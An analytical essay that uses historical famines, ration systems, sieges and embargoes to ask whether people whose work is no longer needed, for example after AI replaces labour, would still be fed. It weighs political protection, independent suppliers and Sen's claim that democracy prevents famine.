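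Migrant workers in the Gulf show that being needed may not be enough to protect workers' welfare. Foreigners make up most of the population of Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the manual work. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a worker's right to live in the country has traditionally depended on one employer. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the construction company Saudi Oger stopped paying thousands of its workers in Saudi Arabia. India's foreign minister said more than 10,000 Indians there were short of food, and the Indian consulate in Jeddah handed out over 15 tonnes of it.

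Saudi Arabia's economy depended heavily on migrants, but an employer could easily replace any one of them. Mohseni describes this problem, in which workers who can't act together get little even when their work is essential. The economy needed Saudi citizens' work less, but they had a claim on the state that the migrants lacked.

### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Rich democracies provide for many people who do no paid work. Their governments spend an average of about 8% of national income on pensions. In the United States, the share of people over 65 living in poverty fell from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in recent years, largely because of Social Security, the public pension. This suggests that people do not necessarily lose provision as soon as nobody needs their work.

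Pensioners have a legal right to their payments only as long as legislators keep the law that grants it. Ephram Nestor paid into US Social Security for 19 years. The government then deported him for past membership of the Communist Party and stopped his pension. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that his contributions had not given him a property right protected from Congress.

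Votes help explain why Congress rarely uses that power. In the 2020 election, 76% of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Children can't vote, and their benefits are less secure than Social Security, which Congress has never let lapse as it did a temporary increase in payments to parents in 2021. The increase included parents with no earnings, and child poverty fell to 5.2% that year on the Census Bureau's broader measure. It rose to 12.4% the following year, after these and other pandemic payments had ended.

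Pensions do not depend on democracy. Germany introduced them in 1889 under Otto von Bismarck, a chancellor whom parliament could not remove. He hoped they would draw workers away from socialism. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent no more on pensions than dictatorships with similar incomes and numbers of old people. Bismarck's motive suggests that rulers may pay pensions partly to keep workers loyal. If so, they would have less reason to continue once they no longer needed workers.

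Family ties matter most for children, because parents feed them whether or not a government helps. But most parents can do this only because they earn a wage, so if they lost their jobs to AI, their children would lose their main source of food. Families can pass on what they have and press politicians for more, but they can't replace the lost wages if no one in the family has an income.

People may also support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. In a 2006 study of 23 European countries, Wim van Oorschot found that people were most concerned about the living conditions of the elderly, followed by the sick and disabled, the unemployed, and finally immigrants, in nearly the same order everywhere. Respondents may also have felt that old people had earned their support, or that the unemployed could find work if they tried. Both attitudes could change if AI made unemployment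 as common as old age. People who expected to lose their jobs would also have a reason to vote for generous benefits.

Disabled people are a smaller group, and in Germany they lost protection quickly. The country had one of the world's oldest welfare states when the Nazis came to power. The Nazis abolished free elections, described disabled patients as "useless eaters", and gassed about 70,000 of them in 1940 and 1941. Hitler stopped the gassing in August 1941, shortly after a Catholic bishop condemned the killings from the pulpit and many families began to ask questions, but staff kept killing patients by other means. In November 1942 Bavaria's interior ministry ordered asylums to give better food to patients who did useful work and to a few other groups, and to take it from the rest, many of whom starved.

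### What separated the groups that ate

The table compares six of these groups. "Political protection" means votes, citizenship or courts that the group could use against whoever controlled its food or land.

| Group | Did others need its work? | Political protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish smallholders, 1847–50 | Partly | Very little | Mass eviction and many deaths |
| Highland tenants, 1846–56 | Little | Very little | Mass eviction, but charity and emigration limited deaths |
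| Citizens of Gulf monarchies | Little | Citizenship, but few political rights | Ample provision |
| Unpaid migrants in Saudi Arabia, 2016 | No longer | Almost none | Food shortages, and aid from India |
| Pensioners in rich democracies | Little | Votes, citizenship and courts | Secure provision |
| Disabled patients in Nazi Germany | Little | Almost none | Killing and starvation |

Demand for a group's labour explains these outcomes poorly, since Gulf citizens and pensioners in rich countries ate well even though their work was not needed. Political protection explains more, but Highland tenants had almost as little of it as the Irish and far fewer of them died, in large part because of outside help.

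People were also more at risk when their provider could easily get rid of them. An Irish landlord could avoid a tax by evicting his tenants, and a Saudi employer could send workers home. But a Gulf ruler can't easily deport his own citizens, and an elected government can't remove its pensioners from the electoral roll. This suggests that a guarantee of food is safer when those who pay for it can't cut their costs by expelling the people who receive it.

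Six cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters. Even if work, political protection, outside help and ease of removal are each treated as simply present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, so six cases leave out at least ten combinations. Historians also write more about disasters than about people who lost their work and found something else, so famous cases probably exaggerate the danger.

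Gulf citizens and pensioners show that people can still be provided for when nobody needs their work. They are much weaker evidence that provision would survive AI, because their societies, like all others so far, still depend on human labour. The Gulf monarchies need migrants to build and repair things, and citizens to serve in their police and armies. Pensioners in rich democracies live on taxes from younger people, many of whom vote and have ageing parents.

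## What happened when one authority controlled the food

Sen admitted that his framework leaves out starvation by force, because it is useful only where soldiers, officials and neighbours respect other people's legal claims. It explains why a labourer in Birbhum could not afford rice, but not why an army surrounds a city or a government takes a village's whole crop.

Devereux (2000), in *Famine in the Twentieth Century*, compiled data on 32 major famines and counted politics as a principal cause of 21. More than 70 million people died in famines during the century. The number of famines attributed to politics depends on how a researcher ranks the causes, because most famines have several. For example, the World Peace Foundation's *Table of Historic Famines, 1870-2024* (2025) attributes the 6.1 million deaths in southern and western India in 1876–78 to drought, colonial exploitation and a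 failure of relief.

Property can also become a danger rather than a protection when others can take it by force. In *The Benefits of Famine* (1994), David Keen described how militias raided the Dinka of southern Sudan in the 1980s and took their cattle. The Dinka had been fairly well off, but their herds made them a target, and they had too little political power to get the raids stopped. Peasants in Bengal survived because they had their own rice and nobody took it.

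### Rations in exchange for the Black Hills

The Sioux of the northern Great Plains lived mainly by hunting bison. In 1868, after a war that had gone well for them, they signed the Fort Laramie Treaty with the United States. The treaty reserved about half of what is now South Dakota for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, and let them hunt outside the reservation while there were enough bison. Giving up any of the reserved land required the signatures of three quarters of their adult men. The government also agreed to give a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day, for four years, to anyone on the reservation who could not provide for themselves. The Supreme Court recounted this history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), reproduced on FindLaw.

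Prospectors then came looking for gold. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the Black Hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. Sioux leaders, who knew about the minerals, refused to sell for less than $70 million. That November President Grant secretly decided that the army would stop keeping miners out. A month later the government ordered Sioux hunters to return to the reservation by the end of January, which the winter made impossible, and then treated those who had not returned as enemies. The Sioux defeated Custer's troops at the Little Bighorn in June 1876 but could not keep up the war. The army took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, which left them, in the Court's words, "completely dependent for survival on rations".

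The Sioux's legal right to rations ran out in 1872. Congress kept paying for them, at more than $1 million in each of the next two years, but it could now stop without breaking its treaty with the Sioux. In August 1876 it voted to spend nothing more on food for them until they gave up the Black Hills and their hunting rights outside the reservation. Commissioners arrived the next month with an agreement already written. Only 10% of the adult men signed it, but Congress made it law.

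| Year | What the Sioux could do if talks failed | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1868 | Hunt and fight | They keep the Black Hills and receive rations for four years |
| 1875 | Hunt | They refuse $6 million for the Black Hills |
| 1876 | Very little, without horses, weapons or a right to rations | They lose the Black Hills in return for rations |

The terms got worse even though the land was the same and the discovery of gold had made it more valuable. This happened because the Sioux no longer had a life they could go back to if they said no, while Congress would have saved money by stopping the rations.

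The new rations were supposed to continue until the Sioux could support themselves, but they came with conditions. Children had to attend school, and people living on land suitable for farming had to work. Control of the food gave officials a say in how and where families lived. One historian the Court quotes found that the government never supplied enough for a full ration, and that people on some reservations were starving or close to it every year for 25 years after the Civil War. Members of Congress saw the food as a gift that should end as soon as possible. Most officials and soldiers who dealt with the tribes thought it better to feed them than to fight them, but that reason for supplying food became weaker once the Sioux could no longer fight.

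The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the United States had taken the land without fair payment. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the Black Hills in 1877, plus 5% annual interest, for a total of more than $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, relying on a 1942 court decision. According to that court, the government had spent more than $43 million on rations under the agreement, two and a half times what the land was worth in 1877, and had added 900,000 acres of grazing land. The majority answered that the rations compensated the Sioux for the loss of their hunting life, not for the land. Even if Rehnquist was right about the value, accepting an offer doesn't show that it was fair when refusing it would mean going hungry.

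The Sioux became dependent on government rations before the northern bison herds collapsed in the early 1880s, while bands on the Canadian prairies became dependent after the collapse. The historian James Daschuk describes in *Clearing the Plains* (2013) how Canadian officials withheld food from hungry bands until they moved to reserves. The Cree leader Big Bear held out for better terms for six years, but signed a treaty in December 1882 as his followers starved.

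The effects of losing the bison have lasted for more than a century. Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, compared Native American nations that had relied on bison with those that had not. People in the bison nations had been among the tallest in the world, a sign of good nutrition in childhood, but the generations born after the slaughter lost that entire advantage. By the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations than in the others. Their income per person is still 28% lower on average. Differences in farmland or self-government do not explain the gap. Feir and colleagues find that a lack of credit made it harder for people to move or take up other work.

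The comparison measures the loss of the bison and everything that followed from it, so it can't show how much harm the ration system did. Both groups of nations also lost land to the United States, so the 28% leaves out any damage they had in common. But the comparison is still a warning that once people have lost a way of feeding themselves, regular rations may keep them alive without giving them the means to develop another.

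### A quota that ignored the harvest

In China the state took control of food to plan its use. By the end of the 1950s it had merged family farms into collectives and banned people from trading or storing grain privately. Villagers ate in communal kitchens and could not move away. Each autumn the state collected part of the harvest, a process called procurement, to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up a reserve. If a village ran short, only the state could help. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside.

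China's 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller per person than the one before. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) estimates that the countryside as a whole still had 2,329 kilocalories per person per day after procurement. By its estimate, people needed 1,871 for hard work and healthy growth, and 804 for bare survival. The survival figure looks very low for people who had to live on it for months, but the average was well above even the higher figure. Other estimates of the food available are somewhat lower, though still above what people needed to stay alive. If these averages are even roughly right, so many people could have died only if the food was very unevenly spread among villages.

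Meng and colleagues found that death rates during the famine were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person, which was not true in other years. Officials may have falsified the records, so the researchers also counted survivors in the 1990 census. Counties with better soil and weather had fewer survivors born around the time of the famine than expected.

They attribute this to planners fixing each area's quota in advance. The planners aimed to take everything villagers did not need for food and seed, so productive areas had to hand over a larger share. The state took more than a year to verify a harvest, so it based quotas on crops from at least two years earlier and did not lower them when a harvest failed.

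An invented example shows why the better farmers starved. Two villages each need 60 tonnes of grain. Planners expect the first to grow 100 tonnes and the second 160, so they require the villages to send 40 and 100 tonnes to the city. Both harvests then fall 20% short. If the planners still collect the full quotas, the first village keeps 40 tonnes and the second keeps 28.

| | First village | Second village | City |
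|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 160 | 0 |
| Actual harvest | 80 | 128 | 0 |
| Grain each has if the state takes the fixed quotas | 40 | 28 | 140 |
| Grain each has if the state takes the planned percentages (40% and 62.5%) | 48 | 48 | 112 |
| Grain each has if the state takes only what villagers can spare | 60 | 60 | 88 |

The second village has lost 32 tonnes and the first only 20, but both still owe the full quota, so the second village, though more productive, ends up with less than half of what it needs. If the city also needs 60 tonnes, the last method feeds everyone and leaves 28 tonnes over. But both that method and the percentage method work only if the planners know how much each village has grown.

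The state used fixed quotas because they gave village leaders less reason to lie about the harvest. Leaders often reported too little so that they could keep more grain, or too much to please their superiors, but a fixed quota did not depend on that year's report. Politics made the system even slower. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians, and Mao cut the meetings of the small decision-making committee from two a week to six a year. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine in July 1959, before that year's procurement, but other leaders did not believe him.

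To see how many deaths this mechanism might explain, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest planners would have expected from each province and compared it with the actual one. Death rates rose with the gap. They calculate that fixed quotas account for 32% to 43% of the deaths, or between 5 million and 19 million people. Other causes could explain the rest, including the zeal of provincial leaders during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise quickly. But zeal does not explain why productive areas suffered more, because their leaders were, if anything, less radical.

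The government began to respond in the summer of 1960, when the worst was mostly over. It let households cook for themselves and plant strips of sweet potatoes, and it sometimes ignored illegal trade in food. These measures mostly gave people back small fallbacks that the state had taken away. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began importing more grain than it exported.

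### Ukraine, where the quotas were not neutral

The Soviet Union had a similar system in 1932, and about 7 million people died in the famine that followed. About 40% of them lived in Ukraine, where the death rate was at least four times as high as in Russia. Historians have argued for decades about why, and nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine. Some believe that he used hunger as a weapon against Ukrainians. Others, such as Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, believe that Ukraine suffered more because it was a grain region with a bad harvest, and that the government had no particular bias against Ukrainians.

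Markevich, Naumenko and Qian assembled figures from Soviet archives to test these explanations in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (2024). Ukraine's harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. The state took less grain as the harvest shrank, but its share rose from a third to almost half. The table shows the grain available from the 1932 harvest.

| | Kilograms of grain per person per day |
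|---|---|
| What people in rural Ukraine needed | 0.78 |
| What they had after procurement | 0.50 |
| What they would have had if the state had taken nothing from them | 1.01 |
| What everyone in Ukraine would have had if no grain had left it | 0.79 |
| What people in the other Soviet republics would have had without Ukrainian grain | 1.00 |

The fourth figure is barely above the need, and would fall just below it if 5% of the grain were lost in storage and transport. But the estimate of need is generous, because it is based on the diet of people doing heavy work. In the famine of 1921, people starved in regions that had less than 0.63 kilograms. By that standard, Ukraine could have fed itself, and the rest of the country did not need Ukrainian grain to avoid famine.

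Markevich and colleagues compared 19 provinces in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. Among provinces that produced the same amount of grain per person, death rates were higher where more of the population was Ukrainian. Their model predicts 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in a wholly Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians. The normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. The pattern also held in Russia and Belarus, so the actions of Ukraine's own government cannot fully explain it. The size of the harvest did not predict how many people died.

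The state also took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians than from others with similar harvests. This seems to explain about half of the difference in deaths. The researchers estimate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. There are no records of deaths by ethnicity, so they inferred these rates from where people lived. They found the same pattern when they compared districts within provinces, which makes it less likely that some other difference between regions explains it.

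This is good evidence of bias, but it does not settle whether Stalin meant Ukrainians to die or was willing to let them die to break their resistance. His government knew that people were starving. Reports had reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, and officials secretly kept a more accurate set of figures. In January 1933 Moscow closed Ukraine's borders so that hungry peasants could not leave. Relief to Ukraine in 1932 was about 15 grams per person per day.

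The Soviet state badly needed grain from Ukrainian peasants, and it feared them because they had resisted collective farming more strongly than most. It responded to that fear by taking their food. This is evidence against the view that people will be fed as long as someone needs or fears them. Similarly, the Sioux did not get better terms after their victory at the Little Bighorn. A stronger party may make concessions to people who can harm it, but it may also attack them, particularly if it expects to win.

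After the famine, grain production in the affected regions recovered much sooner than the population did. The government seems to have sent more tractors to replace the workers who had died. A state that can replace workers with machines loses less when it lets the workers starve.

### Siege and blocked aid

In a siege, people may have money and a legal right to buy food but still be unable to get any, so giving them cash would help very little.

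Israel controls nearly every route into Gaza. On 2 March 2025 it stopped all food and other supplies from entering, and it allowed limited amounts in from 19 May. Gaza could not feed itself. The FAO estimated that summer that only 1.5% of Gaza's cropland was both undamaged and safe to reach. On 22 August the IPC, the body that classifies famines, confirmed a famine in the governorate that includes Gaza City and estimated that more than half a million people in the territory were at its catastrophe level. Israel rejected the finding, accused the analysts of lowering their standards and using unreliable data, and said that Hamas was stealing aid. The IPC replied that it had used an established method for places where surveyors cannot weigh and measure children.

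More food entered Gaza after a ceasefire in October 2025. In December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine, though about 1.6 million people faced crisis levels of hunger or worse. Hunger had fallen within months, without a new harvest. The fighting and the restrictions eased together, so the timing doesn't show how much each had contributed to the hunger, but food was available just across the border the whole time.

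Sudan's army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. The IPC first found famine there in August 2024, in a camp for displaced people near the city of El Fasher. The paramilitaries besieged the city for about 18 months and captured it in October 2025. The following month the IPC confirmed famine in El Fasher and in Kadugli, another town cut off by the fighting.

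By May 2026 nearly 19.5 million people, two in every five Sudanese, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse, according to the World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026), which attributes this to conflict, displacement and restrictions on aid. The Associated Press' *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026) puts 135,000 of them at the catastrophe level. In October the IPC warned that famine could spread in Darfur and Kordofan. Surveys in two South Darfur camps had found acute malnutrition in 38% and 30.8% of children, according to allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026). Both figures exceed the IPC's 30% threshold for famine, but the IPC also requires evidence about food and deaths.

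Drought and a shortage of aid money have added to the hunger caused by the war in Sudan. A drought linked to El Niño has hit about half the country, reducing the amount of food and raising its price, according to allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026). allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026) reports that the Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese political coalition, blames the war and the limits on aid rather than nature. The IPC's account is more convincing because drought and war make each other worse. A family whose crop has failed could normally buy food, move or wait for an aid convoy, but the war has made all of these harder.

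### Why food embargoes between countries often fail

The Sioux, Chinese villagers and the people of El Fasher could get food from only one source, or through one armed group. Whole countries usually have more choice. At the start of 1980, the United States was the world's largest grain exporter, and the Soviet Union had just had a poor harvest. On 4 January, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviet Union. He still allowed delivery of the 8 million tonnes a year that an earlier agreement guaranteed.

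The embargo achieved very little. Argentina refused to take part and sold the Soviet Union most of its exportable grain at a good price, and other exporters also sold more, so the Soviet Union replaced most of the grain it had lost. It wanted the American grain mainly to feed animals, so the remaining shortage meant less meat rather than less bread. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan, American farmers complained about lost sales, and President Ronald Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981.

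Withholding food has worked better against poorer countries with fewer options, as in 1974, when Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba to get American food aid back. In 1965 and 1966, after two droughts, President Lyndon Johnson released wheat to India a little at a time to press its government to spend more on farming and criticise the Vietnam War less. India changed its farm policy, as some of its ministers already wanted, but kept criticising the war. The experience also made it more determined to grow enough grain at home.

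The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade gives one country power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both sides gain from trade, so either can hurt the other by stopping it. The side that can more easily do without the trade has the power. This depends on how much each gains, how quickly it could find another supplier or customer, and how painful the change would be. Hirschman was writing about Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, but little more than 1% of Germany's was with Bulgaria. Ending the trade between them would have been a disaster for Bulgaria but hardly noticeable for Germany.

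Hirschman's account implies that a generous supplier gains more power than a stingy one. Suppose a town spends 100 coins a year growing its own food, and an AI-run supplier offers the same food for 60, making a profit of 5. While the town's farms still work, ending the trade would cost the town 40 coins a year and the supplier 5. But the farmers can't compete, and after a few years they sell their tools and leave. If the farms would take two years to restart, ending the trade would now leave the town without food for two years, while the supplier would still lose only 5 coins a year. The supplier gained this power without deceiving or threatening the town, which was better off every year until the supplier wanted something from it.

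Mohseni's bargaining model describes the same weakness, but Hirschman's account shows that people can end up in it by making ordinary good bargains. A town might avoid it by paying some farmers to stay in business. This would cost up to 40 coins a year if they grew all of the town's food, and proportionately less if they grew only part. A reserve of food would also help.

### What an AI-run supply would change

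AI could remove the delay that killed many people in China. Satellites and sensors can measure a harvest within weeks, and software that already adjusts supermarket orders every day could adjust quotas too. Planners would not have to rely on village leaders who had reasons to lie. If Meng and colleagues are right, a planner with accurate figures could have prevented up to two fifths of the deaths if the leaders had acted on them, but Mao's colleagues dismissed the warning they had. An AI that could change the quotas without their approval would avoid that problem, but people would have to trust it with the decision.

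Better information would have helped Ukraine much less, because the government already knew enough to send grain and chose to take it instead. A government with the same aims and better data could have done more harm. Soviet officials could favour or punish a province, a district or a village, but a system that records every delivery could single out a household. It could also tie the household's food to what its members said, where they lived or whether their children went to school, as Congress did with the Sioux.

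Tighter control can also hurt people nobody means to punish. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied what happened when the Indian state of Jharkhand required fingerprint checks for subsidised grain. The checks did not reduce theft by themselves, and households that had not already registered an ID lost about 10% of their benefits. The state later used the records from the checks to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Theft then fell sharply, but families also received less grain.

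Many people have survived hunger because control of food was incomplete. Chinese villagers ate unripe crops from the fields and traded food illegally. In 1941 the official ration for Jews in the Warsaw ghetto was below 200 kilocalories a day, and smugglers, many of them children, brought in most of what people ate. Cameras, drones and complete delivery records could stop people from getting food in these ways. They would also help catch thieves, so a government might introduce them for good reasons long before anyone used them to starve people.

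Until now, a government that wanted to take people's food has needed many people to help. In August 1932 Stalin complained in a letter that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the grain quotas. Their refusal slowed procurement, and the state took less grain than it had planned. But it did not save the peasants, because Stalin overcame it by sending his closest deputies and accusing local officials of sabotage. If software controlled the silos and lorries, fewer people would be able to refuse.

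The danger would depend partly on how many independent suppliers there were. The grain embargo of 1980 failed because Argentina's government could decide for itself to sell. Ten food companies that all ran on one AI system might look like ten suppliers to a customer, but if the system or whoever controlled it decided to cut that customer off, none of the ten could decide to sell anyway, as Argentina did.

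## Whether elections and a free press prevent famine

Stalin and Mao faced no opposition parties or critical newspapers while villagers starved. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, argued that pressure from both prevents famines, and that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. If he is right, people whose work nobody needs could still protect themselves by voting.

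Sen's claim applies only to "substantial" famines, so it allows for small ones, and only to "independent" countries, which excludes colonies such as British India. The press need only be relatively free, so some censorship does not disqualify a country. Sen does not claim that democracies end ordinary hunger.

He gives two reasons. A free press reports hunger while there is still time to act, and a government that ignores it may lose the next election. A country can have one of these protections without the other. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) reports that Nigeria's newspapers helped bring relief to the north during the drought of 1973–74, even though the country was under military rule.

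India is Sen's main example. He wrote that its famines "disappeared suddenly" once it had elections and a free press. But the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025) lists no Indian famine between 1906 and 1943, when Britain still ruled, and two after independence, in Bihar in 1966–67 and Maharashtra in 1973. Democracy is therefore unlikely to be the only reason famines became rarer, although both later famines were far smaller than the Bengal famine of 1943.

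### Newspapers and votes in Indian states

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, carried out the best-known test of both mechanisms. In their model, some politicians always help people hit by a drought or flood, and some never do. The rest are opportunists, who choose how much effort to make by maximising

*chance of re-election × value of office − cost of effort*

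Efforts to prevent famine win votes only if voters learn about them, so a politician who acts only to win votes does more where newspapers reach more people. Such a politician also does more where more poor people vote and where the incumbent party has a smaller advantage.

Besley and Burgess compared 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992, using equations of this form:

*relief = state effect + year effect + a × shock + b × shock × newspapers + c × newspapers*

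The state and year effects remove lasting differences between states and changes that affected all of India at once. The number *b* shows whether the same shock brings more relief where newspapers sell more copies.

When food production fell by 10%, an Indian state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1% more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28% more. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the effect, probably because they cover local events and poor people can read them. English and Hindi papers made no measurable difference. States with higher turnout and those with closer political competition also responded more strongly, but richer states did not. States distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years just before them.

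These responses were small compared with the losses. On average, when a state's harvest fell by one kilogram per person, its government distributed about 27 grams more per person. Traders and household stocks could fill part of the gap, and relief can save lives if it goes to the people in most need. But the study measures how much food governments distributed and doesn't measure how many people survived. All 16 states also held elections, so the study compares stronger and weaker democratic pressure and can't show how democracies differ from dictatorships.

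### What newspapers could and could not do in Bengal

Bengal's press was still active in 1943, but it was not free. When a cyclone devastated the coastal district of Midnapur on 16 October 1942, the news took nearly a fortnight to reach a senior minister in Bengal's government. Officials hid the full extent of the damage until January because they thought the details would help the Japanese, according to Ó Gráda. They also closed newspapers that supported the campaign for independence, and fined or jailed their editors.

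The authorities did not ban reports of the famine, however. Calcutta's main English-language papers printed prices, assembly debates and news from the districts throughout 1943. But the most influential, the *Statesman*, followed the official line for months, blaming traders and farmers and praising ministers. Its coverage began to change in early July, and in August it published photographs of starving people that made headlines around the world. It later admitted that officials had given it false hopes.

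The photographs came too late to prevent the famine, and a month after they appeared the British war cabinet still refused to divert ships. Bengalis could not vote the war cabinet out, and censorship had kept most of the story from British voters until late September. Bengal therefore supports Sen on both points, since the press warned late and its warning had little effect without pressure from voters.

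### When doing nothing wins more votes

Sen assumes that a government always loses more support by ignoring a famine than by fighting it. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) point out in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* that providing relief also loses support. Buying food for hungry people raises prices or taxes for everyone else, and letting in cheap imports makes farmers lose money.

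In a hypothetical example, a drought threatens 5% of voters. Relief would win the government the support of four in five of them, or 4% of the electorate, but it would also raise prices and lose the government one in 20 of the other voters, or 4.75%. The government would therefore lose support overall by providing relief. If the drought threatened 10% of voters, relief would win 8% and lose 4.5%, so the government would act. A small group can therefore starve in a democracy even when everyone knows about it, unless other voters care enough.

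Dictators face a similar choice but need the support of fewer people, so they can protect a small elite and leave everyone else hungry. North Korea, for example, diverted food aid to officials and soldiers in the 1990s. Foreign aid makes relief cheaper for any government, but Plümper and Neumayer expect democracies to pass on more of the aid.

They tested this on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. Their data include 35 cases in which people died of famine. Nine of these, about a quarter, were in democracies, which made up slightly less than a third of the countries. Famines killed an average of 43,000 people in democracies, compared with 82,000 in dictatorships. Food aid also worked better in democracies. A dictatorship reduced deaths by as much as a democracy only when the famine affected about four times as large a share of its population.

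The averages depend heavily on Bangladesh in 1974, which Plümper and Neumayer count as a dictatorship, with 1.5 million deaths in their data. But Bangladesh had held a multiparty election in 1973 and did not become a one-party state until 1975. Counting it as a democracy would raise the average for democracies to about 189,000 deaths and lower the average for dictatorships to about 25,000. The statistical model also accounts for income, civil war and population, so its results do not depend on these averages alone, but 35 cases are few for so many variables.

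### The disputed famines

Critics of Sen most often cite four famines under elected governments.

| Famine | Estimated deaths | Why elections and the press gave little protection |
|---|---|---|
| Bihar, India, 1966–67 | Uncertain, possibly 50,000 to 175,000 | The state's government denied the famine before an election, and other governments controlled the grain |
| Southern Sudan, 1988 | 250,000 | The victims lived in a war zone, with few seats in parliament and little press coverage |
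| Malawi, 2002 | Between 300 and 85,000 | The government depended on foreign donors |
| Niger, 2005 | Fewer than 100,000 | The victims had little political weight |

In Bihar, drought cut food production to less than half of normal in nine of the 17 districts. In the worst areas, labourers were eating about 1,210 kilocalories a day in May 1967, compared with 1,840 for people who farmed their own land. The central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was. The state government would not declare a famine before the 1967 election. It lost, and its successor declared one on 20 April. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tons of grain, mostly from the United States, which was half of what it had asked for.

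Voters in Bihar removed a government that had failed them, as Sen's theory predicts. But the approaching election had also given that government a reason to deny the famine. Niger's president, re-elected in 2004, likewise told the BBC in August 2005 that his people looked well fed. *Democracy might not prevent famine after all* (2009) summarises research on Bihar, Malawi and Niger which found that democratic politics sometimes weakened protection against famine.

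Malawi's 2002 famine is a harder case for Sen because the country's elections and press worked fairly well. In 1999, 94% of registered voters took part in an election that foreign observers judged substantially free and fair. More than 20 newspapers started after 1994, though 43% of people in one survey said they never got news from a newspaper, and the state ran the only national radio stations. After floods cut the maize crop by about 30% in 2001, the price of maize more than quadrupled. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, blames a breakdown in relations between a weak government and the donors it relied on, whom Malawians could not vote out.

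Whether these cases refute Sen depends partly on what counts as a famine. He describes it as a sudden outbreak of severe deprivation among a considerable part of the population, which fits Bihar. The IPC's threshold is two deaths per 10,000 people a day, equivalent to 73 per 1,000 over a year. Bihar's recorded death rate in 1967 was far lower, at 13.9 per 1,000, compared with a normal rate of about 10. But many deaths went unrecorded, and the statewide average could hide much higher rates in some districts. In Malawi, surveys of the worst-hit communities found 1.9 to 1.96 deaths per 10,000 people a day, just below the threshold.

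Southern Sudan is the strongest counter-example, because 250,000 deaths are clearly substantial. Sudan had an elected parliament and competing newspapers at the time. Sen could answer that democracy also requires civil liberties and a fair hearing for everyone, which southerners did not have. But if a country counts as a democracy only when it gives its hungriest citizens a fair hearing, the claim is close to true by definition and can't be used to predict which countries are safe. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, proposes a narrower test, whether a ruler can stay in power against the people's wishes. The post counted Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe as a democracy by that test, which shows that the test leaves out a lot.

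The World Peace Foundation's data support a weaker version of Sen's claim. Very few famines occur in countries with above-average freedom of expression for their region. Nearly all the exceptions occur where the state has collapsed or lacks the means to act, or where the victims belong to a targeted minority. Countries with free expression also tend to be more peaceful and wealthier, so this pattern does not show how much the press itself helps prevent famine.

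### Hunger that is not news

India has done much worse at preventing chronic hunger than at preventing famine. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, about as many extra people died in India every eight years as died in China's great famine. The political scientist Dan Banik studied Kalahandi, a drought-prone district of Orissa, in *Starvation and India's Democracy*. He contrasts India's impressive response to visible disasters with the "silent emergency" of undernutrition and starvation deaths. In *Poverty, Inequality, and Democracy*, he describes Orissa's response to hunger as short-term and populist, and says politicians hand out favours in return for support instead of making people less vulnerable.

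Newspapers report events, so they give little coverage to a child who is as hungry this year as last year. Voters can also blame a government more easily for a sudden disaster than for a problem that every previous government left unsolved. Ending chronic hunger also costs more, because it takes years of spending on health, wages and food, whereas famine relief may last only months.

Officials may not respond even when the press reports deaths from hunger. *Postcards from the Republic of Hunger* (Mohanty, 2010) describes a national newspaper's reports of about 50 such deaths over two to three years in Balangir, another district of Orissa. Officials did not open even a token inquiry, and local papers largely ignored the deaths.

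If AI reduces wages slowly, the result may look more like Orissa than Bengal, with a few more families going short each year but no month in which the change is news. The first people to lose their incomes would also be at a political disadvantage, on Plümper and Neumayer's argument, because most voters would still have jobs and would pay for the relief. Later, when most voters needed help, a government would have much more to gain by providing it.

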